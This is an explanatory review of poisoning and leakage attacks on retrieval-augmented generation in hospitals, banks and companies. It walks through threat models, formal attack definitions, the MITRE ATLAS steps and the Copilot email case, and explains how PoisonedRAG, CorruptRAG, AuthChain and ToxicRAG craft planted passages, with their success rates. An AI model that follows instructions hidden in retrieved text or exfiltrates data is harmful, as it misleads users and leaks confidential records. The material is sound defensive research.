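# Data poisoning and data leakage in retrieval-augmented generation: threat models and evidence from medicine, finance and enterprise

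## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what does it expose?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. When a user asks a question, the system looks up relevant passages in a collection of documents, called its knowledge base, and the model answers from them. Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020, and RAG has since become the usual way to let a model answer from text that was not in its training data, such as a hospital's protocols, a bank's internal rules or recent news. Anyone who can write to the knowledge base may be able to change what the system tells other people, which is called poisoning. The system may also reveal the contents of private documents to people who question it, which is called leakage.

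### Why organisations use it

A model's knowledge is fixed when it is trained. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three resulting problems: the model cannot answer from a client's files that it never saw, it invents answers where its knowledge runs out, and it cannot point to the passage that supports an answer, even a correct one. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the missing material, is often a poor remedy. It requires access to the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, which many vendors do not release. Its cost grows with the amount of data, and it can degrade the model's existing abilities. With RAG, the organisation edits the documents and leaves the model unchanged. A new protocol takes effect when someone adds the file, and the answer can cite the page it came from. Private files stay out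 of the model's parameters, although the model still reads the passages it needs for an answer.

The clearest adoption figures come from insurance. The European Union's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) and found that nearly two-thirds used generative AI, most still at the proof-of-concept stage. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), 38% of respondents used RAG, 21% used fine-tuning and 27% used neither. Figures for hospitals are less specific. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports on a survey in which 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI in their electronic health records, but that figure includes systems without retrieval. Single deployments can be very large. SMBC Group's *How SMBC-GAI Learned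 to Cross-Search 1.3 Million Internal Documents* describes an assistant that lets the Japanese banking group's staff search regulations, internal notices and operation manuals.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, attributes the gain in accuracy to the system's use of "verified sources and specialised knowledge". That gain depends on somebody having verified the sources, but a system that searches a shared folder or the open web will use whatever it finds there.

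### One question, step by step

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's assistant how long an adult must fast before a morning operation. Before she types anything, the system has already converted each file to plain text and cut the text into passages, also called chunks, because a whole manual is too long to compare usefully with one question. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used passages of 80 to 140 tokens in its experiments, where a token is a word or part of one. Tang and colleagues point out that cutting text at a fixed length can split a thought in the middle, so that the system stores a fragment. Some designs let neighbouring passages overlap, and others use a language model to find where one topic ends and the next begins.

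An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, so that similar texts have nearby embeddings. The embeddings in those same experiments had 384 numbers each. A vector database stores the embeddings and can quickly find those nearest to a given one. The pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also keeps a keyword index, so one search can find both paraphrases and exact strings such as identification numbers. Tang and colleagues cite a comparison in which BM25, a classic keyword search method, beat three popular embedding-based retrievers. The pipeline also stores each document's author and date with the text.

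When the nurse's question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into numbers too. The retriever, the component that selects the passages most similar to a question, compares the two sets. A common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and p that of a passage. The product q · p multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, ‖q‖ and ‖p‖ are the lengths of the arrows. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. In an invented example with only two numbers per embedding, the question is (0.6, 0.8) and the passage on blood tests is (0.8, 0.6). Every arrow in the example has length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

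| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to the question | Reranker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood tests: "Fast for eight hours before a morning appointment." | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Anaesthesia: "Adults stop solid food six hours ahead and clear fluids two hours ahead." | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Canteen: "Breakfast starts at seven in the morning." | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The retriever ranks the blood-test passage first because that passage, like the question, mentions fasting and mornings, but the anaesthesia passage contains the answer. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) calls embedding similarity only "a coarse proxy for relevance". Many systems therefore add a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that reorders the retriever's candidates before the language model receives them. Reranking a million passages for every question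 would take too much computation, so the reranker processes only those candidates.

The system now passes the k highest-ranked passages, called the top-k, to the language model. If k is 1 and there is no reranker, the model receives only the blood-test passage and will probably give the nurse the answer "eight hours". With the reranker, it receives only the anaesthesia passage. If k is 2, it receives both passages with or without the reranker and has to choose between them.

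A reranker helps more when it brings new information. The 2025 review reports that two-stage retrieval significantly improves results on knowledge-intensive tests. The 2026 experiments showed little effect, but their reranker scored passages by cosine similarity again, so it mostly repeated the retriever's ranking. The pipeline in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) reranks with a language model trained specifically for ranking and keeps only some of the retrieved passages.

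Last comes the generator, the language model that writes the answer from the question and the retrieved passages. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, write the whole process in two lines:

D_q = R(q, D)

y = G(q, D_q)

In this notation, q is the question, D the knowledge base, R the retriever, D_q the top-k passages for that question, G the generator and y the answer. The generator also draws on what it learned in training, but the knowledge base can affect the answer only through D_q. A document therefore has no effect unless one of its passages ranks in the top k, but a single passage that does may decide the answer. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, accordingly treat retrieval as the main decision point in a RAG system.

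In newer, "agentic" systems, the language model chooses whether to search, what to search for and how often. Tang and colleagues stress that the stages stay the same and only control over them changes. One question may then start several searches, each giving the model more outside text.

### Poisoned documents and poisoned training data

Knowledge-base poisoning means adding or altering documents in the knowledge base so that the system gives answers the attacker wants. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 135 works on the subject, notes that the attacker "need not touch the model or the user-visible prompt". A forged page on fasting in the hospital's shared folder can be enough if the retriever ranks it highly. PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack of this type, adds passages designed both to be retrieved and to steer the answer.

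Training-data poisoning targets the model rather than the documents it retrieves. The attacker plants text in material that a developer may collect for training, and the text has no effect until a model is trained on it. Its influence is then spread across the model's parameters and cannot be deleted like a file. Removing the text from the training set afterwards does not change the finished model, so the developer has to retrain it or find a way to train out the bad behaviour. A poisoned model can affect everyone who uses it, whereas a poisoned document affects only people whose system searches that document.

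A document in a knowledge base can do harm as soon as the system indexes it, which may be minutes after somebody saves it. An administrator can delete the document quickly, but must also remove everything the system derived from it. In a simple system, that means the passages, their embeddings and any keyword entries. Some of the more elaborate systems in Tang and colleagues' review also write likely questions for each document and index the questions, while others extract facts into a graph. One called RAPTOR groups passages, summarises each group and then summarises the summaries. A false fasting time that reaches a second-level summary can remain after the original page is deleted, unless the operators kept provenance, a record of where each piece of text came from and who changed it. False material can also persist in the notes that some agents save about past tasks.

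The two kinds of poisoning partly overlap, because a retriever is also a trained model. Xu and colleagues include attacks that tamper with its training so that it returns the attacker's passages when a question contains a chosen trigger. Deleting documents removes those passages but does not undo the change to the retriever.

### False statements and hidden instructions

People often use "poisoning" for two quite different things that a document can do. One is to present false information, as the forged fasting page would if it stated that adults may eat until one hour before anaesthesia. The generator works as designed when it repeats that claim, which would mislead a human reader just as well.

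The page might instead contain a sentence meant for the model, telling it to disregard the other passages or to send the reader to an outside website. A nurse would find that sentence odd and read on, but the model may follow it. The model receives its designers' instructions, the question and the passages together as text, and it does not reliably treat the passages as material to read rather than instructions to follow. When a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads, this is called indirect prompt injection. It does not require a knowledge base, since an email or web page that the model opens can also carry the instructions.

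The distinction matters most when building a defence. A filter that looks for commands in retrieved text can catch the second page but not the first, which is an ordinary, well-written statement with a wrong number in it. Checking facts against a trusted source would miss the command in the second page, because an instruction is neither true nor false. Xu and colleagues point out more generally that detecting injected prompts can reduce harm once the text has reached the generator, but does not by itself prevent the poisoning of the collection.

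Attackers can combine the two, which makes published attacks hard to count by type. Of the 64 works in the survey that mainly present attacks, Xu and colleagues class 42 as poisoning before retrieval, 5 as manipulation of the retrieval step, 16 as extraction of private knowledge and 1 as exploitation of the retrieved text. The survey classifies each attack by the first point at which the attacker acts, so a planted document full of commands counts as poisoning. The last figure therefore does not show that injection is rare.

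### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Computer security traditionally classifies harm by three properties, which Xu and colleagues apply to RAG. Integrity means that information is free of unauthorised changes, as when the label on a medicine bottle still gives the dose that the pharmacist put there. The hospital's assistant loses integrity when the forged page changes the answer it gives the nurse. If the system can also act, for instance by booking an operating theatre or sending a letter, it can act on a wrong answer before anyone has read it.

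Availability means that a service works when people need it. Two of the attacks in the survey, Blocker and MutedRAG, disrupt availability without crashing the system by planting passages that lead the generator to refuse legitimate questions. Staff may well mistake these refusals for the model's ordinary caution or a gap in the documents.

Confidentiality means that only people with a right to information can learn it. RAG makes this unusually hard to maintain, because the system often has to use text that it must not repeat. Xu and colleagues call such text protected knowledge. The system may use it to support an answer but must not reveal more of it than the organisation's policy permits. An attacker can sometimes learn a secret without seeing the text, because the presence of a document can itself be confidential. Arzanipour and colleagues describe someone who questions a medical assistant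 to find out whether a particular diagnosis appears in its index, and so may learn something about a named patient. In their finance example, a user probes a system to check whether it holds a particular firm's confidential audit reports or investment strategies.

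## Who is the attacker, and what can they do?

A forged page on fasting is a serious threat if any visitor can upload files to the hospital's shared folder, and a much smaller one if only two pharmacists can. Security researchers therefore describe the attacker before the attack. This description, called the threat model, has to state the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. The budget is usually the number of documents the attacker can plant or questions they can ask.

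Published results mean little without these details. In the attack that Zou, Geng and colleagues presented in *PoisonedRAG* (2025), as Xu and colleagues summarise it, the attacker knows the target question, has chosen the false answer, can write to the knowledge base and plants five passages per question. The system then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set. In another attack, Topic-FlipRAG, the attacker tries to shift a system's stance on a whole topic and need not know the exact questions that people will ask. This attack scored 0.49 with one model, on a measure computed over a set of questions. The two figures do not show which attack is more dangerous, because the attackers start with different knowledge and have different goals.

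### Four adversaries and a missing permission

Arzanipour and colleagues sort attackers into four types by their access to the models and their prior knowledge of the data. A black-box attacker can only ask questions and read the answers, while a white-box attacker can inspect some or all of the internals, such as the retriever's parameters, the generator's parameters or the stored embeddings. Prior knowledge can cover the models' training data, the knowledge base or both.

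| | No prior knowledge of the data | Partial or full knowledge of the data |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-box access** | Unaware Observer | Aware Observer |
| **White-box access** | Unaware Insider | Aware Insider |

An example of an Aware Observer is a man who has a copy of his sister's discharge letter and questions a hospital's assistant to find out whether it holds that letter. An engineer who maintains the vector database but has never read a file in it is an Unaware Insider. Arzanipour and colleagues call the Unaware Observer the weakest type and the Aware Insider the strongest. They don't rank the other two because which is stronger depends on the attacker's goal.

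The word "insider" can mislead, because anyone can download several of the popular retrievers, so an outsider may know every parameter of the one a hospital uses. The two scales are also less independent than the paper presents them. White-box access can include the stored embeddings, and embedding inversion can turn those back into text, wholly or in part, so an Unaware Insider may soon become aware.

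A more serious gap is that neither scale covers permission to write to the knowledge base, which poisoning depends on. A receptionist who knows nothing about language models but can save a file to the indexed folder could poison the system, yet would rank as an Unaware Observer, the weakest type. An Aware Insider could not poison it without a way to add or change documents, even if they could read every parameter and document.

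*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates what attackers know from what they control. It lists four capabilities for attacks on generative AI: query access, control of training data, control of the model, and "resource control", which is the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model will read while in use. Poisoning a knowledge base requires resource control, while extracting data by questioning the system requires query access, and many people have only one of the two. Some services return the probabilities of the words along with the answer, which gives an attacker with query access more information.

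The same taxonomy's terminology is less helpful, because it reserves "data poisoning" for attacks on training data and classifies knowledge-base poisoning as indirect prompt injection, with PoisonedRAG as an example. Grouping the two attacks by capability makes sense, since both require resource control. But a security team using this classification to choose defences might buy a filter for hidden commands and wrongly assume that it also catches false statements.

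Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth attacker goal, "misuse enablement", to integrity, availability and confidentiality (which they call privacy). Here the attacker wants the system to produce output that its owner has forbidden. One example from Xu and colleagues' survey is PANDORA, which plants harmful material for a RAG system to retrieve.

### When has an attack succeeded?

Arzanipour and colleagues also define the main attacks mathematically. Such definitions determine what a test measures, so each is worth checking against what attackers do.

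**Membership inference.** The definition takes the form of a game between an adversary and a challenger, who runs the RAG system:

1. The challenger tosses a fair coin, b. If b = 1, the challenger picks a target document d* from the knowledge base D. If b = 0, the target comes from outside D.
2. The adversary sends a question q.
3. The challenger runs the system and gives the adversary the question, the answer y and the target d*.
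4. The adversary guesses b, and wins if the guess is right.

The system protects membership if, for every document d* and every adversary A with realistic computing power,

| Pr[A(q, y, d*) = b | d*] − ½ | ≤ δ

where δ is negligibly small. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the formula measures how far the adversary departs from that. The outer bars mean that a win rate well below one half also counts, because somebody who is reliably wrong has learned something too.

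The steps are in an unrealistic order because the adversary asks the question before seeing the target document, whereas real attackers start from the document. Among the membership attacks that Xu and colleagues describe, for example, S²MIA compares the target text with the system's output, and IA asks questions whose answers depend on whether the document is in the system.

The adversary's win rate depends heavily on whether it learns the target document before or after asking its question. Suppose a hospital's index holds 10,000 letters, the system retrieves five per question, and each letter is equally likely to come up. An adversary who does not yet know which letter is the target has a 5 in 10,000 chance, or 0.0005, of asking a question that retrieves it. In every other round the adversary can only guess, and is right half the time. The win rate is then 0.0005 + 0.9995 × ½ = 0.50025,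 even if the system recites every letter it retrieves. An adversary who had the letter first could ask about its details and win almost every round.

The privacy condition is stricter than it appears from the game, because it must hold for each document separately and against every adversary, including one that always happens to ask about the letter in question. That adversary would expose the leak, but a tester who played the game many times and reported the average would pass a system that leaks everything. Giving the adversary d* before it asks its question would solve this problem.

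Even with the order corrected, the condition is strict. If no single document may noticeably change any answer, the assistant cannot use a fact that only one document contains. Arzanipour and colleagues nonetheless expect a retriever to meet the condition if it uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to the similarity scores.

**Verbatim leakage.** Let S be the sensitive part of the knowledge base. Leakage occurs if

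there is an s in S such that s ⊆ y

which means that a sensitive item appears inside the answer. The accompanying text speaks of the model emitting "part of the sensitive content", but the formula requires the whole item. If s is a patient's letter, an answer that copies out only the diagnosis does not count. Dividing S into single facts would fix that case, though a paraphrase would still escape.

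For a typical attack, the paper offers a looser measure. The attacker sends a question with one part that draws the retriever towards a topic and another that tells the generator to repeat what it received. The attack succeeds if the similarity between the answer y and any retrieved document dᵢ reaches a chosen threshold τ, written sim(y, dᵢ) ≥ τ. This catches near-copies, but it covers all retrieved documents, including public ones, so quoting a public guideline counts as a success. It may also miss a one-word diagnosis taken from a long letter.

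Neither formula depends on who is asking, so showing a surgeon her own patient's letter counts as a leak, just as showing it to a stranger would. Xu and colleagues avoid this by judging disclosure against the organisation's policy. That is closer to what people mean by a leak, but it works only where the organisation has a policy precise enough to check an answer against.

**Poisoning.** The attacker adds a set of documents, D_poi, so that the knowledge base becomes D′ = D ∪ D_poi. The attack on a question q* succeeds if

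R(q*, D′) ∩ D_poi ≠ ∅

or in words, if the retriever returns at least one planted document. Suppose the hospital's system retrieves five passages for the fasting question. Four give the correct rule and the forged page comes fifth. The generator follows the majority and tells the nurse the right time, yet by this definition the attack has succeeded. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, require a second condition as well, that the text then leads the generator to the attacker's answer. Attack success rates normally count answers, so a rate based on retrieval alone will tend to look higher for the same attack.

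The retrieval test is easy to run and does not require anyone to judge whether an answer is wrong. It measures exactly what the designer of a retriever needs to know, but it is a poor measure of harm to the person who asked the question.

The definition has two further limits. It covers only added documents, although Xu and colleagues list an attack, The Silent Saboteur, that edits existing ones, and somebody might also do harm by deleting the page with the correct rule. It also sets no budget. The surrounding text mentions "a small number" of documents, but the formula would be equally satisfied by an attacker who flooded the index with thousands. A criterion closer to the usual experiments would limit the number of planted documents to some budget B and look at the answer:

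|D_poi| ≤ B and G(q*, R(q*, D′)) ∈ Y*

where Y* is the set of answers that the attacker wants.

**Trigger-based poisoning.** Here the attacker does not target one question but every question that contains a chosen word, such as a company's name. Arzanipour and colleagues write Q_T for that set of questions. When one of them, q, arrives, the attacker constructs the text p that the retriever will find most similar to it:

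p* = argmax over p of sim(E(p), E(q))

where E is the embedding model. The corresponding document then goes into the knowledge base. Taken literally, this means that the attacker reads each question as it comes in, writes a document to match and gets it indexed before the retriever runs. Anyone able to do that could probably change the answer directly. Real attackers plant their text in advance and have to guess what people will ask. A more realistic version would maximise the average similarity over the questions they expect:

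p* = argmax over p of the average of sim(E(p), E(q)) for q in Q_T

This is harder because one passage must now lie close to many different questions. GASLITE, one of the attacks in the survey, works roughly by optimising planted text against a sample of questions about a concept so that the text also ranks well for questions outside the sample.

### Known questions and unknown ones

In their survey, Xu and colleagues classify studies by surface, layer, objective and target (SLOT). The surface is the point where an attacker first acts, and the layer is the matching point where a defender can intervene. The difference between a question the attacker knows and one the attacker must guess is central to this classification. They count each study once, under its main contribution.

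| Point in the system | Attack studies (surface) | Defence studies (layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base, before retrieval | S1: 42 | L1: 4 |
| Retrieval | S2: 5 | L2: 12 |
| Retrieved text, as the generator reads it | S3: 1 | L3: 21 |
| Access to private knowledge | S4: 16 | L4: 19 |

Most attacks begin with the documents, but few defences do, a gap of 42 to 4. The four L1 defence studies concern provenance, or tracing a bad answer back to the passage responsible. These counts describe a selected literature and don't measure how often attacks happen. A language model helped cut 8,262 records to 552 eligible works, and experts then chose 132 of those and added three. Even so, the gap is too wide to be explained by a few doubtful choices.

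The attacker's objective is to compromise integrity, availability or confidentiality. Targets fall into two classes, T1 and T2. In T1, the attacker chooses a fixed set of questions or records before starting. Examples are PoisonedRAG and membership inference, which tests whether a particular document is in the collection. In T2, the attacker wants to affect answers across questions that nobody has asked yet, or to recover as much as possible from a collection whose contents are unknown. Examples are Topic-FlipRAG and Spill the Beans, an extraction attack that gets the system to output whatever its collection holds.

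Of the 64 attack studies, 31 are T2, compared with only 2 of the 56 defence studies. Only 1 of the 15 evaluation studies centres on such attacks. This gap matters because many defences inspect one question at a time. If an employee asks an assistant 300 harmless-looking questions and each answer contains one sentence of a confidential contract, every exchange might pass inspection even though the employee ends up with most of the contract. To detect this, a defence has to track what each user has already received. Poisoning can be just as gradual. If each answer about a company is only slightly too favourable, the bias is visible only across many answers, such as a month's worth.

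Many targets fall between the two values. Someone will certainly ask the hospital's assistant about fasting, but the attacker cannot know whether the nurse will type "nil by mouth from when?" or a full sentence. An attack tested only on the exact wording it was written for may fail on other wordings. One benchmark in the survey, PoisonArena, tests this by asking the poisoned system reworded questions, and Xu and colleagues credit it with partial T2 coverage.

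SLOT's four labels don't cover the attacker's knowledge, access or budget. Xu and colleagues ask researchers to report these separately, along with whether the attacker knew about the defence. Few defence papers test an attacker who did, though Xu and colleagues name RobustRAG and RAGShield as notable exceptions.

### The attack as a sequence of steps

Security teams often work from catalogues of techniques instead of formal definitions. The best known for AI is *ATLAS* (2020), which the American non-profit MITRE keeps updating. Its July 2026 release divides an attack on a RAG system into steps, so a team can check whether it would notice each one.

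An attacker first finds out which sources the system indexes, perhaps from public documentation or the references in its answers (listed in ATLAS as "Gather RAG-Indexed Targets"). The attacker then writes text that users' questions will retrieve ("Retrieval Content Crafting") and puts it where the system will index it ("RAG Poisoning"). The text may contain false information, hidden instructions or both, so ATLAS, unlike the NIST taxonomy, does not treat poisoning as a form of injection. A separate entry, "Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application", covers the routes open to outsiders, including email, shared documents and support tickets.

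"False RAG Entry Injection" has no counterpart in Arzanipour and colleagues' definitions. The attacker hides a fake document inside a real one, formatted so that the generator treats it as a separate search result, possibly with its own title, author and date. According to MITRE, this gets past data-monitoring tools and makes the fake harder to remove. An administrator who searches the index for the fake document will not find a separate entry for it, because it exists only as text within a legitimate document.

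For confidentiality attacks, ATLAS has one entry for collecting internal documents by prompting the assistant and another for collecting passwords and other credentials. People paste credentials into internal documents, the system indexes those documents, and an attacker who controls the assistant can then ask it for the credentials.

MITRE grades all of these entries "Demonstrated", one step below "Realized", the grade for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. In one of its cases, researchers emailed a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The system indexed the message automatically, and when Copilot later retrieved it, the instructions inside led Copilot to send out confidential data. The researchers needed only an email address to write to, not an account at the company. There is less ready-made advice on defence. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* page in D3FEND,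 its companion catalogue of countermeasures, does not yet link the technique to any of the digital artefacts that D3FEND uses to match attacks with defences.

### A hospital, a bank and a company

*Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) presents a threat model for a company assistant that answers staff questions from internal documents. Ward and Harguess define the system's purpose, trace how data moves through it, identify threats using ATLAS and a similar list from the security group OWASP, score each threat by likelihood and impact, and choose controls. The table below applies similar questions to three invented but ordinary systems.

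| | Hospital assistant: guidelines and patient notes | Bank's research assistant: filings and news | Company assistant: mail and shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can write** | Guideline editors; clinicians, through their notes; patients and other clinics, if the system indexes their messages | Listed companies, through their filings; anyone who can get a story onto an indexed news site | Every employee; anyone who can send the company an email |
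| **Who can ask** | Clinical staff; patients, if there is a public version | Analysts and traders | Every employee, ideally within their own permissions |
| **Worth stealing** | Diagnoses; the fact that a named person is a patient | Which companies the bank is following; its own notes, if indexed | Passwords in old files, salaries, contracts |
| **Worth changing** | Doses, fasting times, allergy warnings | The picture of a company's debts or prospects | Payment details, internal rules |
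| **Published assumptions that fit** | Known question and write access, for an insider (PoisonedRAG); known record and black-box access (membership inference) | Known topic but unknown questions (Topic-FlipRAG, trigger-based poisoning) | An outsider who can write but not ask (the Copilot case); an employee who takes whatever turns up (Spill the Beans) |
| **Assumptions that fit badly** | An outsider with free write access to the guidelines | Trial questions put to the live system | An outsider who knows what else is in the index |

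In the hospital, the guidelines and the patient notes need separate threat models. Clinical questions are fairly standard, so it is reasonable to assume that an attacker can predict them. It is less plausible that the attacker can insert five passages into guidelines maintained by a committee, unless the attacker is a member or the hospital imports outside guidelines without checking them. Far more people can write patient notes. If the system filters its search by patient, a false sentence in a note should affect only answers about that patient. Without this filter, a remark about fasting in one patient's file could appear in an answer about another patient.

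Somebody who wants to push up a share price can publish text but cannot query the bank's assistant. This is nearly the reverse of the usual black-box attacker, who can query a system but cannot see inside it. Several black-box attacks in Xu and colleagues' survey use feedback from the system to improve the text by trial and error. An outsider would have to practise on a replica and hope that the bank's system behaves the same way. A listed company that lies in a filing risks prosecution, so an obscure news site is a safer place to plant false text. The filings and news that an attacker could steal are already public, but the bank's choice of which to collect is secret. Membership inference could therefore still be worthwhile, but it would require access to the assistant.

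For the company assistant, Ward and Harguess distinguish outsiders from insiders. An outsider must study the target, prepare the material and find a way in before planting a document. An employee can skip these steps, which makes the attack faster and possibly harder to detect. If the system indexes incoming email, the employee loses much of this advantage, because an outsider can get a document in by sending an ordinary email. The employee can still reach more people, because an email normally enters only the recipient's index, whereas a file in a shared folder can affect everyone's answers.

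Ward and Harguess also include the unwitting insider, an employee who uploads a compromised document in good faith, such as a price list from a hacked supplier. Checking the employee's identity and permissions would not stop this, because the employee is genuine and is allowed to upload the file.

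## How does a poisoned document change an answer?

To change an answer, an attacker has to get a passage past both the retriever and the generator. The retriever selects passages without checking whether they are true or even answer the question, and the generator then has to find an answer in whatever it receives.

This line of research began with an attack on the retriever alone. According to *RevPRAG* (2024), a paper on detecting poisoned answers, Zhong and colleagues changed a passage's tokens in 2023 to bring its embedding closer to those of a set of training questions. This produced meaningless strings that ranked highly for many different questions. When Zou and colleagues tried this attack on a RAG system, the planted strings made up 99% of the texts retrieved for the target questions from Natural Questions, but the system gave the attacker's answer only 1% of the time because the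 strings contained no answer for the generator to use.

### The optimisation problem behind PoisonedRAG

PoisonedRAG deals with both components. The attacker chooses M questions and a false answer for each, and can plant N passages per question. The task is to find the set of planted passages, D_poi, that solves

maximise over D_poi: (1/M) Σ 1[G(qᵢ, R(qᵢ, D ∪ D_poi)) = aᵢ]

Here qᵢ is one of the chosen questions and aᵢ is the false answer to it. As before, D is the clean knowledge base, R the retriever and G the generator. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the system gives the false answer and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all M questions, so the whole expression is the attack success rate.

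In Zou and colleagues' threat model, the attacker cannot solve this problem directly because they can neither read the knowledge base nor query the generator. The problem would still be hard with full access. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that some steps, such as choosing the most probable next word, have no gradient, which an optimiser needs to work out which small change would help.

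Zou and colleagues therefore replace the problem with two conditions that each planted passage p should meet:

Retrieval condition: p ∈ R(q, D ∪ D_poi)

Generation condition: G(q, {p}) = a

The retriever must return the passage for the question, and the generator must give the false answer when it sees that passage alone.

Only the first condition, that the planted passage is retrieved, is strictly necessary, although Zou and colleagues call both necessary. The second, that the passage can mislead the generator on its own, is not, because several planted passages could together imply a falsehood that none of them states. It is still a sensible rule of thumb, since a passage that cannot mislead the generator alone is unlikely to do so next to four correct ones. An attack that meets both conditions can still fail, because the generator may follow the four correct passages instead.

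The two conditions can also conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. A fluent false statement contains an answer but may use different words from the question and so rank too low. PoisonedRAG resolves this by joining two pieces of text, p = S ⊕ I, where ⊕ means placing one after the other:

1. The attacker has a language model write I, a text of about 30 words that supports the false answer. The attacker then tests I by giving a model only I and the question, and has it rewritten if the false answer does not come back. In the experiments this took between one and three attempts on average.
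2. The attacker puts S in front of I to raise the similarity to the question. A black-box attacker simply copies the question. A white-box attacker, who knows the retriever's parameters, starts from the question and swaps words to increase the score further:

S = argmax over S′ of sim(E(q), E(S′ ⊕ I))

For the hospital's assistant, such a passage would open with the question of how long an adult must fast before a morning operation and then state, in the tone of a guideline, that one hour is enough. The copied question does not weaken the false statement, because the statement is written as its answer.

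Zou and colleagues also planted each piece separately. The table gives the success rate for the black-box attack and, in brackets, the share of the five retrieved passages that were planted.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (S) | 3% (100%) | 6% (100%) | 2% (100%) |
| False statement only (I) | 69% (48%) | 100% (99%) | 57% (36%) |
| Both | 97% (96%) | 99% (100%) | 91% (89%) |

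On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, the attack needs both the copied question and the statement that answers it, but on HotpotQA the copied question added nothing. HotpotQA questions tend to name several people or things, so a statement that answers such a question probably repeats enough of the names to rank highly on its own.

### Two passages in a million

In two of the three tests, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the retriever searches Wikipedia, with 2,681,468 and 5,233,329 clean texts respectively. In the third, MS MARCO, it searches 8,841,823 texts from the web. Zou and colleagues picked 100 questions with short factual answers from each test and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to every question. They planted five passages per question, and the retriever returned five texts for each.

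With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Success rates ranged from 88% to 99% across all eight generators, which also included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna. All of these models are now several generations old.

The scoring slightly overstated the attack's success, because it counted any output that contained the attacker's answer. One attack counted as a success even though GPT-4 answered that Andrew Lloyd Webber composed *The Phantom of the Opera* in this universe and John Williams composed it in an alternate one. When Zou and colleagues read the answers themselves, the success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

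The planted share of the collection is tiny:

5 ÷ 2,681,468 ≈ 0.0000019, or about two in a million

Yet the same five passages can fill all five retrieved places, and on average they filled 4.8. The retriever ranks passages by how close they are to the question, so only a closer clean passage can keep a planted one out. Adding a million pages on other subjects would not keep the planted passages out. In a further test on 21,015,324 passages from Wikipedia, nearly eight times as many as before, the attack still succeeded on 95% of the questions from Natural Questions.

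The attacker needs a way to write to the knowledge base and, above all, must know what question users will ask. The attack usually still works if the question is worded differently. When GPT-4 reworded the target questions after the passages were in place, the success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. But of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, only 0.3% brought up a planted passage, and none of the answers changed. This narrow targeting limits the damage but also makes the attack hard to notice, because staff who test the system with their own questions will probably see nothing wrong.

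### One document instead of five

Five passages take more effort to plant than one and are easier to notice, but they also put the attacker in an unusually strong position. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the right answer, so five planted passages will easily outnumber those. When they allowed PoisonedRAG only one passage per question, its success rate on Natural Questions was between 52% and 69%, depending on the generator.

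CorruptRAG plants a single passage and assumes that the attacker knows the correct answer, which is usually easy to look up. The passage describes that answer as outdated and presents the false one as the latest finding. This gives the generator a reason to discount the correct passages retrieved alongside it. A second version uses a language model to rewrite the passage as ordinary prose, so that it can also affect answers to related questions.

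*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces AuthChain, an attack designed for questions that connect several facts. The attack first breaks the question into what the user wants to know, the people or things mentioned and the relations between them. One language model then checks whether a draft passage covers all of these, and another revises the draft if it does not. Finally, the attack adds a recent date and claims the backing of a suitable institution. The generator then has one passage that covers the whole question, while the correct passages may each cover only a part.

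The poisoned documents in *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tell a longer story. Each one says the correct answer used to hold, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists authorities that supposedly agree on the new one. In the paper's example, about the cast of a 1995 film, the document claims that newly catalogued studio contracts have corrected an old error in the credits.

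| Attack, with one planted document per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, as tested by Zhang and colleagues | 52–69% | 60–83% | 55–69% |
| CorruptRAG, both versions | 85–97% | 84–98% | 85–96% |
| AuthChain | 74–81% | 85–90% | 74–85% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

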